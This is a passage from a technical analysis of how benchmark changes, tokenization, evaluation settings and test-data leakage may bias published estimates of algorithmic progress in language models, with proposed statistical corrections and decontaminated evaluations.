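WikiText first appeared in 2016, so papers from 2012 to 2015 could report only Penn Treebank scores. The few scores that determine the early end of the trend are therefore mostly from the Penn Treebank, while the record for later years combines all three benchmarks.

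The preferred law's separate constants keep this change of benchmarks from creating a false trend, although the data determine them only loosely. Without these constants, the false trend could be large. For the smallest model and corpus in the data, the fitted law predicts a loss of 5.13 nats on the Penn Treebank and 4.67 on WikiText-103 in the reference year, a difference equivalent to more than four years of progress.

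The constants don't give each benchmark equal influence on the shared rate of progress. Consider a simplified fit in which all models have the same size and the same amount of data. If $\hat\gamma_b$ is the yearly gain estimated from benchmark $b$ alone, the shared estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\sum_b S_b\,\hat\gamma_b}{\sum_b S_b}, \qquad S_b = \sum_{i \in b} (Y_i - \bar Y_b)^2.$$

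Here $Y_i$ is the publication date of model $i$, and $\bar Y_b$ is the average date for benchmark $b$. The weight $S_b$ depends on both the number of models and the spread of their dates. If the dates are spread evenly over a period, $S_b$ grows with the square of the period's length.

Suppose the Penn Treebank scores run evenly from 2012 to 2023 and an equal number of WikiText scores run evenly from 2016 to 2023. The weights are then in the ratio $11^2$ to $7^2$, so the Penn Treebank determines 71% of the shared rate. With half as many models as WikiText, it would still determine 55%. The real data have few scores from the early years, which makes the Penn Treebank's weight smaller than this, but a model published six years before the average date still contributes 36 times as much to $S_b$ as one published one year before that date.

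Biases on the two texts can therefore offset each other. Suppose a change of corpus adds 0.027 nats a year to measured progress on WikiText, as in the earlier invented record, and the Penn Treebank's age and format subtract 0.01 from measured progress there. If WikiText has a weight of 29% and the Penn Treebank 71%, the shared rate is off by less than 0.001 nats a year, even though the rate on each benchmark is off by at least 0.01.

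The mix also affects how to interpret the apparent speed-up after 2017. The rate before 2017 comes almost entirely from models tested on the Penn Treebank, which mostly shared one training set, so changes of corpus could hardly have inflated it. The later rate comes from a mixture of benchmarks and corpora. Overlap bias would make the later rate look faster, but the transformer also arrived in 2017, and a real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

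### From probabilities to a score

Two researchers can score the same model on the same test text and publish different perplexities. In this table, the low end of the range for adaptation comes from Lazaridou and colleagues. The other sizes come from Ho and colleagues, who took most of them from other researchers' experiments.

| Change in scoring | Effect on perplexity | Likely pattern over the years | Effect on measured progress |
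|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-word tokens instead of words | about 30% lower in one recurrent network | one-time step from about 2018 | too fast |
| Undoing formatting artefacts in WikiText | about 10% lower for GPT-2 | noise, or a step if it became customary | too fast if raw scores are the standard |
| Adapting the model during the test | 1 to 10% lower | mostly noise | either way |
| Longer stride | about 10% higher | drift as models grew | too slow |
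| Longer context | roughly 1 to 6% lower each year | trend | too fast, unless longer context counts as progress |

### Words and pieces of words

The recurrent networks of the 2010s mostly predicted whole words. GPT-2 and its successors predict sub-word tokens, so a word like "contactless" can become "contact" followed by "less". The second piece is fairly easy to guess after the first. Splitting words therefore lowers the average loss per token, even when the model gives the whole text the same probability.

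For this reason, *When to Review* (2026) does not compare its perplexities for a Llama model with those an earlier paper reported for GPT-2-type models on the same test.

The correction is simple if the token counts are available. The total loss over a text doesn't depend on how one divides it up afterwards. If a text has $n_s$ sub-word tokens, $n_w$ words and $n_b$ bytes, and the loss per sub-word token is $L_s$, then

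$$L_{\text{word}} = \frac{n_s}{n_w}L_s, \qquad \text{word-level perplexity} = e^{L_{\text{word}}}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{n_s L_s}{n_b \ln 2}.$$

Lazaridou and colleagues did the first conversion for their own results, adding up the negative log-probabilities of each word's pieces.

Take a passage of 1,000 words, 1,200 sub-word tokens and 5,000 bytes, on which a model has a loss of 3.0 nats per sub-word token:

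- The perplexity per sub-word token is $e^{3.0} = 20.1$.
- The total loss is $1{,}200 \times 3.0 = 3{,}600$ nats, or 3.6 nats per word, so the word-level perplexity is $e^{3.6} = 36.6$.
- In bits, the total is $3{,}600 / 0.693 \approx 5{,}194$, which gives $5{,}194 / 5{,}000 \approx 1.04$ bits per byte.

All three figures describe the same predictions, but if a researcher entered 20.1 in a table of word-level scores, the model would appear 0.6 nats better than it is. At the measured rate, that error is equivalent to nearly six years of progress, or more than 2,000 times as much compute.

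Splitting words into even slightly more tokens can lower perplexity substantially without improving prediction. The 30% reduction in the table is a drop of 0.36 nats. A network with a word-level perplexity of 60 would show a drop of about that size if the same total loss were divided among 10% more tokens. Sub-word tokens can also bring a real advantage, because a network that has learned "contact" and "less" can handle "contactless" without having seen it. Only converting the results to a common unit separates the real gain from the apparent one.

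Bits per byte can compare models with different tokenizers if both models predict the same characters. It can't correct for one model predicting an unknown-word marker where the other has to spell out the rare word. Predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one, so this difference favours the older word-level networks, particularly on the Penn Treebank. It partly offsets the advantage that newer models get from unconverted scores.

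Ho and colleagues expect the switch to sub-word tokens to appear as a one-time change around the first GPT models, exaggerating progress at that time. In the invented eleven-year record, a step of 0.36 nats in the middle would add 0.049 nats a year, close to half the measured rate, if every later model's score were unconverted. However, most models in the dataset have vocabularies of similar size on each benchmark, so the real effect must be much smaller. If a fifth of the later scores were unconverted, the step would add about 0.01 nats a year.

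### Cleaning the text and adapting to it

WikiText has added spaces around punctuation and extra symbols around hyphens inside words. Radford and colleagues reversed such formatting changes before scoring GPT-2, which lowered the model's perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 10%. If the reversal is exact, the cleaned text carries the same information as the original, so one can still divide the total loss by the original number of tokens.

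A 10% drop in perplexity from cleaning the test text equals a year of measured progress. The cleaning only removed a handicap for GPT-2, so it isn't quite fair to call the score inflated. Networks trained on WikiText's own training set had already been trained on that format. The bias depends on how consistently developers clean the text. If only some do, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the models, which mostly adds noise. If cleaning became more common over the years, it added to the measured improvement among web-trained models.

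Adapting the model during the test, usually called dynamic evaluation, changes what the score measures. The evaluator scores a stretch of text, trains the model on it for a few steps, then moves to the next. Each token gets its probability before the model trains on it, so the method doesn't reveal the answers in advance, but the model can learn the test's vocabulary and style from earlier stretches. NLP-progress marks these scores with an asterisk.

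In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, adaptation lowered the perplexity of the network trained on older text by 1% on news (from 22.45 to 22.17) and by 9% on scientific abstracts (from 23.07 to 20.98). On news, updating only 198,000 of the 287 million parameters worked just as well as updating all of them. The benefit evidently depends on the test text, so one can't correct published scores by subtracting a standard amount.

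Ho and colleagues excluded non-standard evaluations where they could identify them, but papers often left out the details. They expect the remaining cases to act mostly as noise, with some upward bias if adaptation during testing improved over time. The direction of the bias depends on when researchers used adaptation. If they used it mainly for the last recurrent networks and dropped it for very large transformers, which would take more compute to retrain during a test, it would lower perplexity scores in the middle of the period and have little effect on the slope.

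### Stride and context length

A transformer can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so an evaluator scores a long text through a window that moves along it. The stride is how far the window moves each time. If the window and stride are both 1,024 tokens, the windows don't overlap. The model then predicts the first token in each window with no preceding text, and the average token with about 512 tokens of it.

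With a stride of 512, the evaluator scores only the second half of each window after the first. Each token scored in those windows has at least 512 tokens before it, but the model must run twice as often as with non-overlapping windows. A stride of one gives every token almost the full window but takes about 1,000 times as many runs as non-overlapping windows.

Larger models cost more to run, so their developers tended to use longer strides. According to a figure that Ho and colleagues take from the software company Hugging Face, this raises perplexity by about 10% at realistic settings, enough to hide about eleven months of progress. Ho and colleagues treat stride as a source of variation that doesn't strongly influence their findings. But to the extent that strides grew along with models, they make measured progress too slow.

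Context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, has also grown, and this probably has the largest steady effect. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Ho and colleagues combined two published relations between context length and loss, one of them from Llama 2 models, with data on how context lengths changed over time. They concluded that the yearly drop in loss from longer context may have been 10 to 60% of the drop from algorithmic progress.

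Longer context may contribute 0.01 to 0.06 nats a year, compared with a measured gain of 0.105 nats a year. If the measured gain includes all of that contribution, the doubling time without longer context would be 6.8 to 15 months instead of 6.1. The upper end seems unlikely for these benchmarks, because once a model's context covers a whole WikiText article (about 4,100 tokens on average), extending it only adds unrelated articles.

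Longer context is partly a real advance. Researchers developed several methods mainly to make it practical, including FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute how each token relates to the others. When a new design lets a model use text that an older one couldn't, an estimate of progress should include the gain. But longer context also takes extra compute, which the usual count of six operations per parameter per token leaves out, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from uncounted compute.

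An evaluator can also give a model more context without changing its training. Lazaridou and colleagues gave their network a memory of 384 tokens in training and 1,600 in testing. Any gain from the longer test memory alone is due to the scoring rule. Comparing old and new models at the same context length, for several lengths, would help separate this gain from the gain due to better designs.

Context length also affects the estimated value of the transformer. Transformers may make better use of distant text than recurrent networks do, so Ho and colleagues caution that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context could show a larger advantage than tests with less. They didn't control for context length when they estimated that using the transformer was equivalent to having 9.6 times as much compute.

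## Statistical corrections to the historical record

To check their estimate for possible distortions, Ho and colleagues dropped some kinds of model, added terms to the fitted law, counted training data in other ways and refitted the law to parts of the record. Only one of these checks uses information about what the training text contained, and it addresses leakage, not domain match.

### What each adjustment removes

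Ho and colleagues excluded retrieval models and models that imitate another model's outputs, which removed some of the models best able to exploit overlap between training and test data. A retrieval model can copy a leaked passage from its database, and an imitator can inherit what its teacher learned from text not included in the imitator's own token count. Ordinary networks that memorized leaked passages remain in the set of models analyzed.

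Another selection rule may have the opposite effect. When a paper reported ten or more models, the rule gave priority to the one with the lowest perplexity in each category. If the paper compared training corpora, this could favour the corpus closest to the test text.

The other adjustments gave these doubling times:

| Change to the preferred fit | Median (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
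| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| All models kept, with correlated errors within each paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |
| Data counted as tokens seen, known pass counts only | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0* |
| Data counted as tokens seen, unknown pass counts set to one | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2* |
| Repeated passes discounted, known pass counts only | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9* |
| Repeated passes discounted, unknown pass counts set to one | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4* |
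| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |
| Only non-transformers | not reported | −11.7 to 8.0 |

*95% intervals; the others are 90%.

None of the reported medians is longer than 6.1 months, so no adjustment slows the estimated progress. However, this pattern is sensitive to errors in the data. In the preprint, where the preferred median was 8.4 months, Ho and colleagues got 9.1 months by counting tokens seen and setting unknown pass counts to one. After they corrected the data, the same calculation gave 1.7 months. The corrections also shortened the preferred median by 2.3 months, a larger change than either the vocabulary term or the refit without test-trained models produced.

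Giving each benchmark its own constant barely improves the fit's predictions, lowering the squared error on left-out models from 0.0476 to 0.0468 at best. Also giving each benchmark its own rate of progress lowers the error to 0.0422. Comparing those rates would help check for overlap, because training corpora began to include Wikipedia again but apparently never included the 1989 Wall Street Journal. If overlap produced part of the trend, progress should look faster on WikiText than on the Penn Treebank. But the Penn Treebank's age and format could also make progress look slower there, so the difference would probably overstate the effect of training on Wikipedia.

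The vocabulary term adds a multiple of the logarithm of vocabulary size to the predicted loss. It can't correct for sub-word scoring on both test texts at once. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is about a fifth of the usual size for WikiText-103 but five times the usual size for the Penn Treebank. A coefficient that accounted for a false drop of 0.36 nats on WikiText-103 would therefore predict a rise of about 0.35 nats on the Penn Treebank, where splitting words also makes the loss per token look lower. The term probably changes little because vocabularies within each benchmark are similar in size.

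Pass counts matter because networks trained on the small official training sets often went through them many times; some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. A network that makes 100 passes over the Penn Treebank's training set sees 93 million tokens, although the set has fewer than a million. Counting tokens seen shrinks the difference in data between such a network and one trained on a single pass over ten billion tokens of web text, from about 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. This changes the estimated value of data but doesn't account for where the text came from. Excluding those with unknown pass counts also reduces the sample by about 100 models.

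A doubling time of −7.3 months in the table means that effective compute halves every 7.3 months. Infinitely fast progress corresponds to a doubling time of zero, and no progress corresponds to an infinite doubling time, so an interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months includes infinitely fast progress and excludes no progress. Intervals for the yearly growth rate would be easier to interpret.

The fit to non-transformers could have been the most informative about overlap, because recurrent networks were mostly trained on fixed official training sets. But it uses only about half the models, and Ho and colleagues considered the result too noisy to rely on.

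Agreement among the twenty versions of the law can't rule out overlap bias, because none of them includes a variable for overlap. Testing them on held-out models can't rule it out either. If later models usually trained on more Wikipedia text, a date term that stands in for the amount of that text will still predict a held-out model's loss quite well.

One of the comparison versions suggests how much of the date's effect a single characteristic of the models could explain. Without date terms, the law's squared error is 0.0629 at best. Giving transformers their own scaling exponents lowers it to 0.0567, a reduction over a third as large as the one from adding date terms. A variable for the type of corpus might have a similar effect, but only fitting it would show whether it does.

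### Refitting without models trained on the test text

The published version of the paper has a check that the preprint lacks. Ho and colleagues sorted the models by whether they had trained on the training and test texts of WikiText, then did the same for the Penn Treebank. About 2% had trained on neither text, about 85% on the training text only, and about 13% on both. When they fitted the law to the 85%, they got a doubling time of 5.7 months.

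Removing those 13% of models slightly shortened the doubling time, whereas it should have lengthened it if leakage in them had greatly inflated the original estimate. The date factor also has a larger effect in the new fit. It cuts the data term by 4.2% a year, compared with 3.7% in the full fit, and the parameter term by 0.9% a year, compared with practically nothing. This is the best evidence in the historical record that leakage doesn't produce most of the trend, but it is weak because the interval runs from 1.7 to 12.6 months, which includes a doubling time twice as long as the original.

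The refit does less to address domain match, because the 85% can include networks with very different exposure to text like the test set. Examples are a recurrent network trained only on WikiText, a web-trained network later fine-tuned on WikiText, and a network like Megatron-LM, whose corpus included Wikipedia but not the test articles.

Fine-tuning is especially hard to account for in the law. Ho and colleagues generally count both the original corpus and the fine-tuning text in a model's training data size. Adding WikiText-103's training set to a corpus of 8.7 billion tokens increases the total by only 1.2%. With the fitted exponent of 0.030, this lowers the law's data term by less than 0.04%, even though the network has just trained on text from the same source as the test. If fine-tuning became more or less common over the years, the date terms will include part of its effect.

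### Testing the case that the bias is small

Ho and colleagues argue that inconsistencies in training and evaluation don't substantially undermine their results. They give four reasons, apart from the refit:

- Most of their models learned from larger corpora than the benchmark's own training set, so differences in training sets should have a minor effect.
- The direction of that effect is ambiguous. The absence of Wikipedia should show up as unusually poor WikiText scores for a small number of models, such as GPT-2.
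- Better methods lower perplexity by about 10% a year, which is more than changes in evaluation could plausibly explain.
- Researchers have long used perplexity on these texts as a standard measure, so differences in it should broadly reflect real differences in capability.

The first reason conflicts with other facts in the same paper. Most models in the record probably never trained on a large general corpus. Of the 230 models in the transformer analysis, 127 are not transformers, and most of those are recurrent networks. Some transformers also learned from official training sets. When Ho and colleagues break down the improvement from a 2016 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer, they attribute none of it to more data, which is consistent with the two having training sets of the same size. The finding that 85% of models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text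 is further evidence, although that group includes fine-tuned models. Epoch AI has published the project's code, and Ho and colleagues released the data with it, so other researchers can count the models of each type.

The effect could still be minor for the opposite reason. If nearly all the models learned from official training sets, overlap was constant for nearly all of them. But even a few web-trained models can have a large influence on the fit, because they tend to come late and have by far the largest corpora.

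The second reason is valid but incomplete. Domain match fell when developers moved to web text and recovered when they included Wikipedia again, so the bias could have either sign. But an effect of unknown sign can still be large, and it should widen the uncertainty in both directions. The published interval comes from refitting the law to resampled models, which measures how much the result depends on which models were sampled but can't reveal an error that all the samples share.

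The claim about GPT-2 depends on which models are compared. Among all models in the record, the few trained without Wikipedia are at a disadvantage. Among web-trained models alone, later models trained on Wikipedia have an advantage over earlier ones trained without it, and this affects many more models.

As for the third reason, a change of 0.2 nats can produce a quarter of the measured trend even if it happens only once. The distortions that Ho and colleagues list also add up to more than that. Sub-word tokens account for a drop of 0.36 nats, undoing WikiText's formatting for 0.11, and adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources for 0.39. Longer strides offset about 0.10 of this, leaving a total of 0.76 nats. That is almost the 0.77 nats that a step in the middle of the invented eleven-year record would need to produce the entire trend.

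These changes don't rule out progress, because few models will have benefited from all three, most of the scores used comparable vocabularies, and some of the 0.39 nats probably reflects better training text in general. But their effects are not small compared with the trend, so the case for progress has to depend on how few models each change affected.

The fourth reason is the weakest. Perplexity comparisons were fairly reliable while models shared a training set, but GPT-3's developers withheld its scores on Wikipedia-based tests because test text had leaked into the training data.

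### Better data and better use of data

Even a perfect count of tokens would leave the fit unable to separate better data from better use of data. The scaling law of Subramanyam and colleagues shows why. It includes a number $Q$ for the quality of the training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the exponent on quality. Suppose that quality grows steadily over the years, $Q = e^{\kappa(Y-Y_0)}$, while better methods multiply effective data by $e^{m(Y-Y_0)}$. The data term becomes

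$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-(\beta m + \theta\kappa)(Y-Y_0)}.$$

This has the same form as the data term in the augmented scaling law, with $\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta m + \theta\kappa$. The fit determines only the sum, because any combination of $m$ and $\kappa$ that gives the same sum predicts the losses equally well. If half of the published value of 0.038 came from better data, methods alone would double effective data about every 13 months instead of every 6.6.

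A separate value of $Q$ for each model could break the tie if models from the same year had different values. Few such values exist for historical corpora. A measure of noise, like the one Subramanyam and colleagues used, would be about the same for clean corpora with and without Wikipedia, even though including Wikipedia improves the WikiText score. Separating general quality from domain match would require at least one more variable, with a different value for each test text.

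Evidence from outside the record can limit how much general quality contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a large comparison of training corpora in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, with a reported tenfold gain for the best new dataset. If that holds for the corpora in the record, better web text can account for only a small part of a 22,000-fold improvement. Under the perplexity fit, however, the Pile's 0.39-nat advantage on WikiText would by itself count as a 160-fold gain. Much of that advantage must therefore be specific to the test text, or the fit must greatly overestimate the compute equivalent of a drop in loss, or both.

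### Corrections that researchers could still try

The most direct correction is to record each model's training text and add it to the law:

$$L = f_b(N, D, Y) - \delta_1 O_1 - \delta_2 O_2.$$

Here $f_b$ is the existing law for benchmark $b$. $O_1$ is 1 if the model trained on the benchmark's own training set and 0 otherwise. $O_2$ is 1 if the test is WikiText and the model's other training text included Wikipedia, and 0 otherwise. The Penn Treebank serves as a comparison because its text is financial news, where training on Wikipedia shouldn't help much except by making the model better in general. Researchers would also need to code fine-tuned models separately from those trained only on the official set.

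Only about 2% of the 231 models, or four or five, can be used to estimate $\delta_2$, and some of those may have scores only on the Penn Treebank. The law's predictions for left-out models are typically off by about 0.22 nats, the square root of 0.047. With five models from five different papers, the estimated average effect of lacking Wikipedia would have a 90% confidence margin of about ±0.16 nats. The real margin is probably wider because models from the same paper tend to have similar errors, with a correlation of roughly 0.45 according to Ho and colleagues. Such a test could easily miss an effect as large as the extra gain on Wikipedia from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was 0.14 to 0.39 nats.

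The indicators would also be strongly correlated with variables already in the law. Models trained only on official sets are mostly older and always have small corpora. Let $r$ be the correlation between an indicator and the date once model size and corpus size are held fixed. Adding the indicator multiplies the variance of the date coefficient by roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2},$$

unless it also explains a lot of the remaining error. If $r$ were 0.8, the uncertainty would grow by two thirds. Applied to the yearly growth rate of effective compute, that would stretch the published interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months into one of about 2.5 to 26 months. A fit could then remove the bias and still be too imprecise to show how large it had been.

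Ho and colleagues already have difficulty separating the effects of scale and methods, because the two improved together. Epoch AI names this as one of the main limitations of the work. Corpora changed over the same period, so their effect is hard to separate as well.

Fitting a separate trend to each type of training text avoids comparing unlike corpora, but it can't estimate $\beta_{\text{data}}$ for models trained only on a benchmark's official training set. On any one benchmark, these models all have the same number of training tokens (103 million for WikiText-103 and 930,000 for the Penn Treebank), so the benchmark's constant absorbs the whole effect of corpus size. One could still measure how fast loss fell with overlap held fixed, but converting that fall into effective data requires a value of $\beta_{\text{data}}$ from elsewhere. In the published fit, that value comes largely from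 comparing official training sets with bigger corpora, where overlap differs most.

An independent estimate of how much scale improves performance could help. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes one using the length of tasks that AI systems can complete instead of perplexity. It estimates the benefit of extra compute within two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, then subtracts actual compute growth from the growth implied by the trend in task length. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the perplexity estimate. But it includes improvements made after the main training run, and the paper warns that results from two families may not generalize.

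The same idea would work in part for perplexity. GPT-2's different sizes share a training corpus, so comparing them would measure the effect of extra parameters alone. It wouldn't measure the effect of extra data, and larger models in a family may gain more from any test text that leaked into the corpus. The limit of three models per paper also discards much of this information. For example, the record originally had 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of language models.

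### Bounds instead of a single answer

When the data can't determine the effect of overlap, researchers can assume a range of values and report how the result changes. Suppose a share $p$ of the models benefits from overlap by $\delta$ nats, and those models are on average $d$ years newer than the whole sample. If the publication dates have a standard deviation of $s$ years, overlap adds about

$$\frac{\delta\,p\,d}{s^2}$$

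nats a year to the trend, ignoring differences in scale. With $d$ and $s$ both set to two years for illustration, the 6.1-month doubling time would become:

| Effect of overlap on affected models (nats) | 13% of models affected | 30% of models affected |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (later corpora match worse) | 5.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 0.1 | 6.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 0.2 | 7.0 months | 8.5 months |
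| 0.4 | 8.1 months | 14 months |

The share of models affected matters as much as the size of the effect and is easier to find out. A full version of this exercise would raise the affected models' scores by each assumed amount and refit the whole law, so that the value of data could also change.

The refit by Ho and colleagues is a rough check on the middle column, since 13% is about the share of models that trained on both the training and test texts. If those models had gained 0.4 nats, excluding them should have given a doubling time of around eight months. The refit gave 5.7 months, which is mild evidence against so large an effect, but eight months is well within the refit's interval.

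### Later re-analyses

Two later papers question the estimate without correcting it for overlap. Whitfill addresses only selection bias, and his simulation does not model the contents of the corpora.

Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by combining the gains from known innovations. They trained small networks of up to 29 million parameters on C4 and found that transformers improve faster with compute than recurrent networks do. Extrapolating this difference to 2023 budgets and including the gains from other innovations, they estimated a gain of 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. They suggest that this remainder could come from data selection, tokenizers, smaller innovations or errors in their extrapolation. They ran no experiments comparing datasets, partly because perplexity is "a dataset-relative benchmark".

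The 22,000-fold and 3,360-fold gains cover different periods, so their ratio of 6.5 is not a sound estimate of what changing corpora contributed. The first gain is for 2014 to 2023, while the second is for 2012 to 2023, at the 2.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues report. Over those eleven years, the eight-month doubling time they quote would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, which is 28 times the 3,360-fold gain.

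The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the difference between the two scaling exponents. Changing that difference by 25% moves the total from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves still match the small-scale experiments. The unexplained factor could be far larger than 28, or only about three.

Their results suggest another explanation for the date terms. If a transformer's advantage grows with compute, and training budgets grow about fourfold a year, some of the apparent yearly progress comes from larger budgets. Overlap and this growing advantage would both make later, larger models look better than the law predicts, so correcting for one could remove part of the other's effect.

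## New measurements that control the training or test text

Statistical corrections can only rework scores that already exist. In new measurements, researchers can choose the test text, the training text or both.

### Deleting test text before training

The most direct protection against leakage is to delete the test passages from the training corpus. Magnusson and colleagues did this for Paloma, whose sources include both WikiText-103 and the Penn Treebank. They divided the 16 sources into 546 domains, such as a single Reddit forum or field of research, so that nobody has to assume that progress on one kind of text holds for the rest. Their procedure has four steps:

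1. Split the test texts into paragraphs, and ignore any with fewer than 13 words or symbols, because short ones often match by accident.
2. Store the remaining paragraphs in a Bloom filter, the kind of index used in the GPT-2 overlap check.
3. Look up every paragraph of the training corpus, and delete the whole document if any paragraph matches.
4. Train on what is left.

Deleting whole documents costs little training text:

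| Corpus | Share of documents deleted |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.753% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 0.733% |
| RedPajama | 0.099% |
| Dolma | 0.062% |
| C4 | 0.010% |
| mC4, English part | 0.002% |

These rates cover all the test sources except code, so they don't show how much of WikiText each corpus contained. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the Pile's rate may be the highest because its makers deliberately repeated some sources.

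The search finds only exact copies of a paragraph, but it deletes the whole article if even one paragraph matches. Suppose a Wikipedia article has 20 paragraphs, and each has an 80% chance of having changed since WikiText's makers copied it. The chance that all 20 have changed is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, so the search would nearly always find the article if both versions had the same formatting. The Penn Treebank's unknown-word markers and missing punctuation would prevent most matches, so a web page with the original 1989 story would stay in the corpus unless the search undid those changes.

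Magnusson and colleagues also gave their models the same order of training documents and scored them all by the same rule. They scored each document separately and split long ones into non-overlapping windows, so differences in stride couldn't affect the comparison. They used bits per byte to compare models with different vocabularies.

This cleaning does not remove domain match, because a corpus without the WikiText test articles may still contain millions of other Wikipedia pages. A test with hundreds of domains can help detect the problem. If one model beats another by a similar margin in every domain, its advantage is probably general, whereas an erratic margin is more likely to come from exposure to particular kinds of text. The model trained on the Pile did unusually well on some research fields and programming languages but not on others, which Magnusson and colleagues suggest may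 reflect what the Pile happened to include.

The procedure has to happen before training, so it can't correct the historical record. Researchers could retrain old designs on cleaned corpora, or start a new record with models whose developers ran the search. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each domain. Among Paloma's six networks, the ranking by WikiText perplexity correlated at 0.83 with the ranking on HellaSwag, the test about everyday situations, and at −0.67 with the ranking on a set of hard science questions, so it can't be a good guide to both. But six networks are very few, and even rankings on the same task were unstable, with an average correlation of 0.51 between one saved copy of the networks and the next.

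### Testing on text that didn't exist yet

A model can't have trained on text written after its release. The software release *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024) uses this fact to test models on research papers, code and news from the previous week or two. It adds up the negative log-probabilities that a model gives to the new text, and a lower total is better. A later paper, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), reports results for 80 models on 14 categories of text, expressed as a compression rate. This is the size to which an ideal compressor could shrink the text using the model's predictions, divided by the original size. In the notation used earlier for converting scores between tokenizers,

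$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{n_s L_s}{8\,n_b \ln 2} = \frac{\text{bits per byte}}{8},$$

since a byte has eight bits. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* lists 6.9 for Google's Gemma 4 31B on English Wikipedia. If the figures are percentages, as the definition implies, that is 0.55 bits per byte.

Fresh text eliminates almost all leakage, but a new code project can include old files, and a new Wikipedia article can reuse a paragraph from an existing one. The test's curators would have to remove such copies.

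A bigger problem for measuring progress is that fresh text favours recent models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) finds that Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. LLaMA's compression got sharply worse on text from after its training data ended, while Llama 2's declined gradually, even past its own cutoff of September 2022. Llama 2 would therefore have a larger lead on text from 2023 than on text from 2019, partly because its training data were more recent.

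In the news experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, a gap of about 15 months raised the loss by 0.06 nats, or roughly 0.05 nats a year. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, scoring old and new models on the same fresh text would add about 0.05 nats a year to measured progress, nearly half of the 0.105 nats a year in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The Penn Treebank produces the opposite error, since its growing time gap penalizes newer models.

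One could instead test each model on text from the first few months after its own training data ended. The time gap would then be the same for every model, but the test texts would differ, and some would be harder to predict. Thomas and colleagues could subtract that difference because they had trained a separate model on each year's text. An efficiency estimate would need a similar set of reference models, all of the same design and size.

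### New text from a familiar source

Models trained on text similar to the test set also keep their advantage when the test text is newer. Of the 14 categories on the leaderboard, five are code from GitHub, five are scientific papers, two are Wikipedia articles, and the other two are BBC news and fan fiction. Developers have long trained on Wikipedia and GitHub, so a model can be well prepared for new pages from these sites that it has never seen. If later corpora contain more code and more papers, models trained on them will score better on ten of the 14 categories, even if they are no better at predicting other writing.

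The clearest evidence for this effect comes from forecasting series of numbers, such as hourly temperatures or daily exchange rates, rather than text. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained on large collections of other series. All the observations to be predicted were from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model, so none could have been in the pretraining data.

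The pretrained models won in five of seven groups of series. Their largest advantage was on weekly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, where their error was 28% below that of the best classical method. Wikipedia page visits also make up most of the training data of TimesFM, one of the pretrained families. That training data comes from the same source as the test data but from earlier years, ending in late 2023.

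Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether Wikipedia visits suit all pretrained models by comparing TimesFM with another pretrained family, Chronos, on identical series, so that the difficulty of the series cancels out. TimesFM's average rank was 0.53 places better than that of Chronos on Wikipedia visits but only 0.09 places better on everything else. They describe the effect as modest and as an association, since it rests on one training collection and one matching domain.

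The same comparison would work for text. Researchers could compare two language models, one trained with Wikipedia and one without, to see whether the first has a larger lead on new Wikipedia articles than on other new writing. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend holding out whole domains as well as dates from training. For language models, this would require good prose unlike anything in the training corpora, which is difficult to find when the corpora cover much of the web and their developers don't publish the contents.

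### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can also compensate for differences in training data after models have been trained. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, train every model on the same relevant data just before the test. A model that has already trained on plenty of similar data should gain little from this, while one that hasn't should catch up.

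They tried it on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to their training text. To hold compute fixed, they fitted

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta I + r,$$

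where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold $c_e$, more compute doesn't help. $I$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

Before the extra training, $\theta$ was over 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models for three passes over the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens) for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens) for GSM8K. Afterwards, $\theta$ was small and statistically insignificant on both tests. They also measured how far the newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute. The extra training reduced this improvement to a sixth of its original size.

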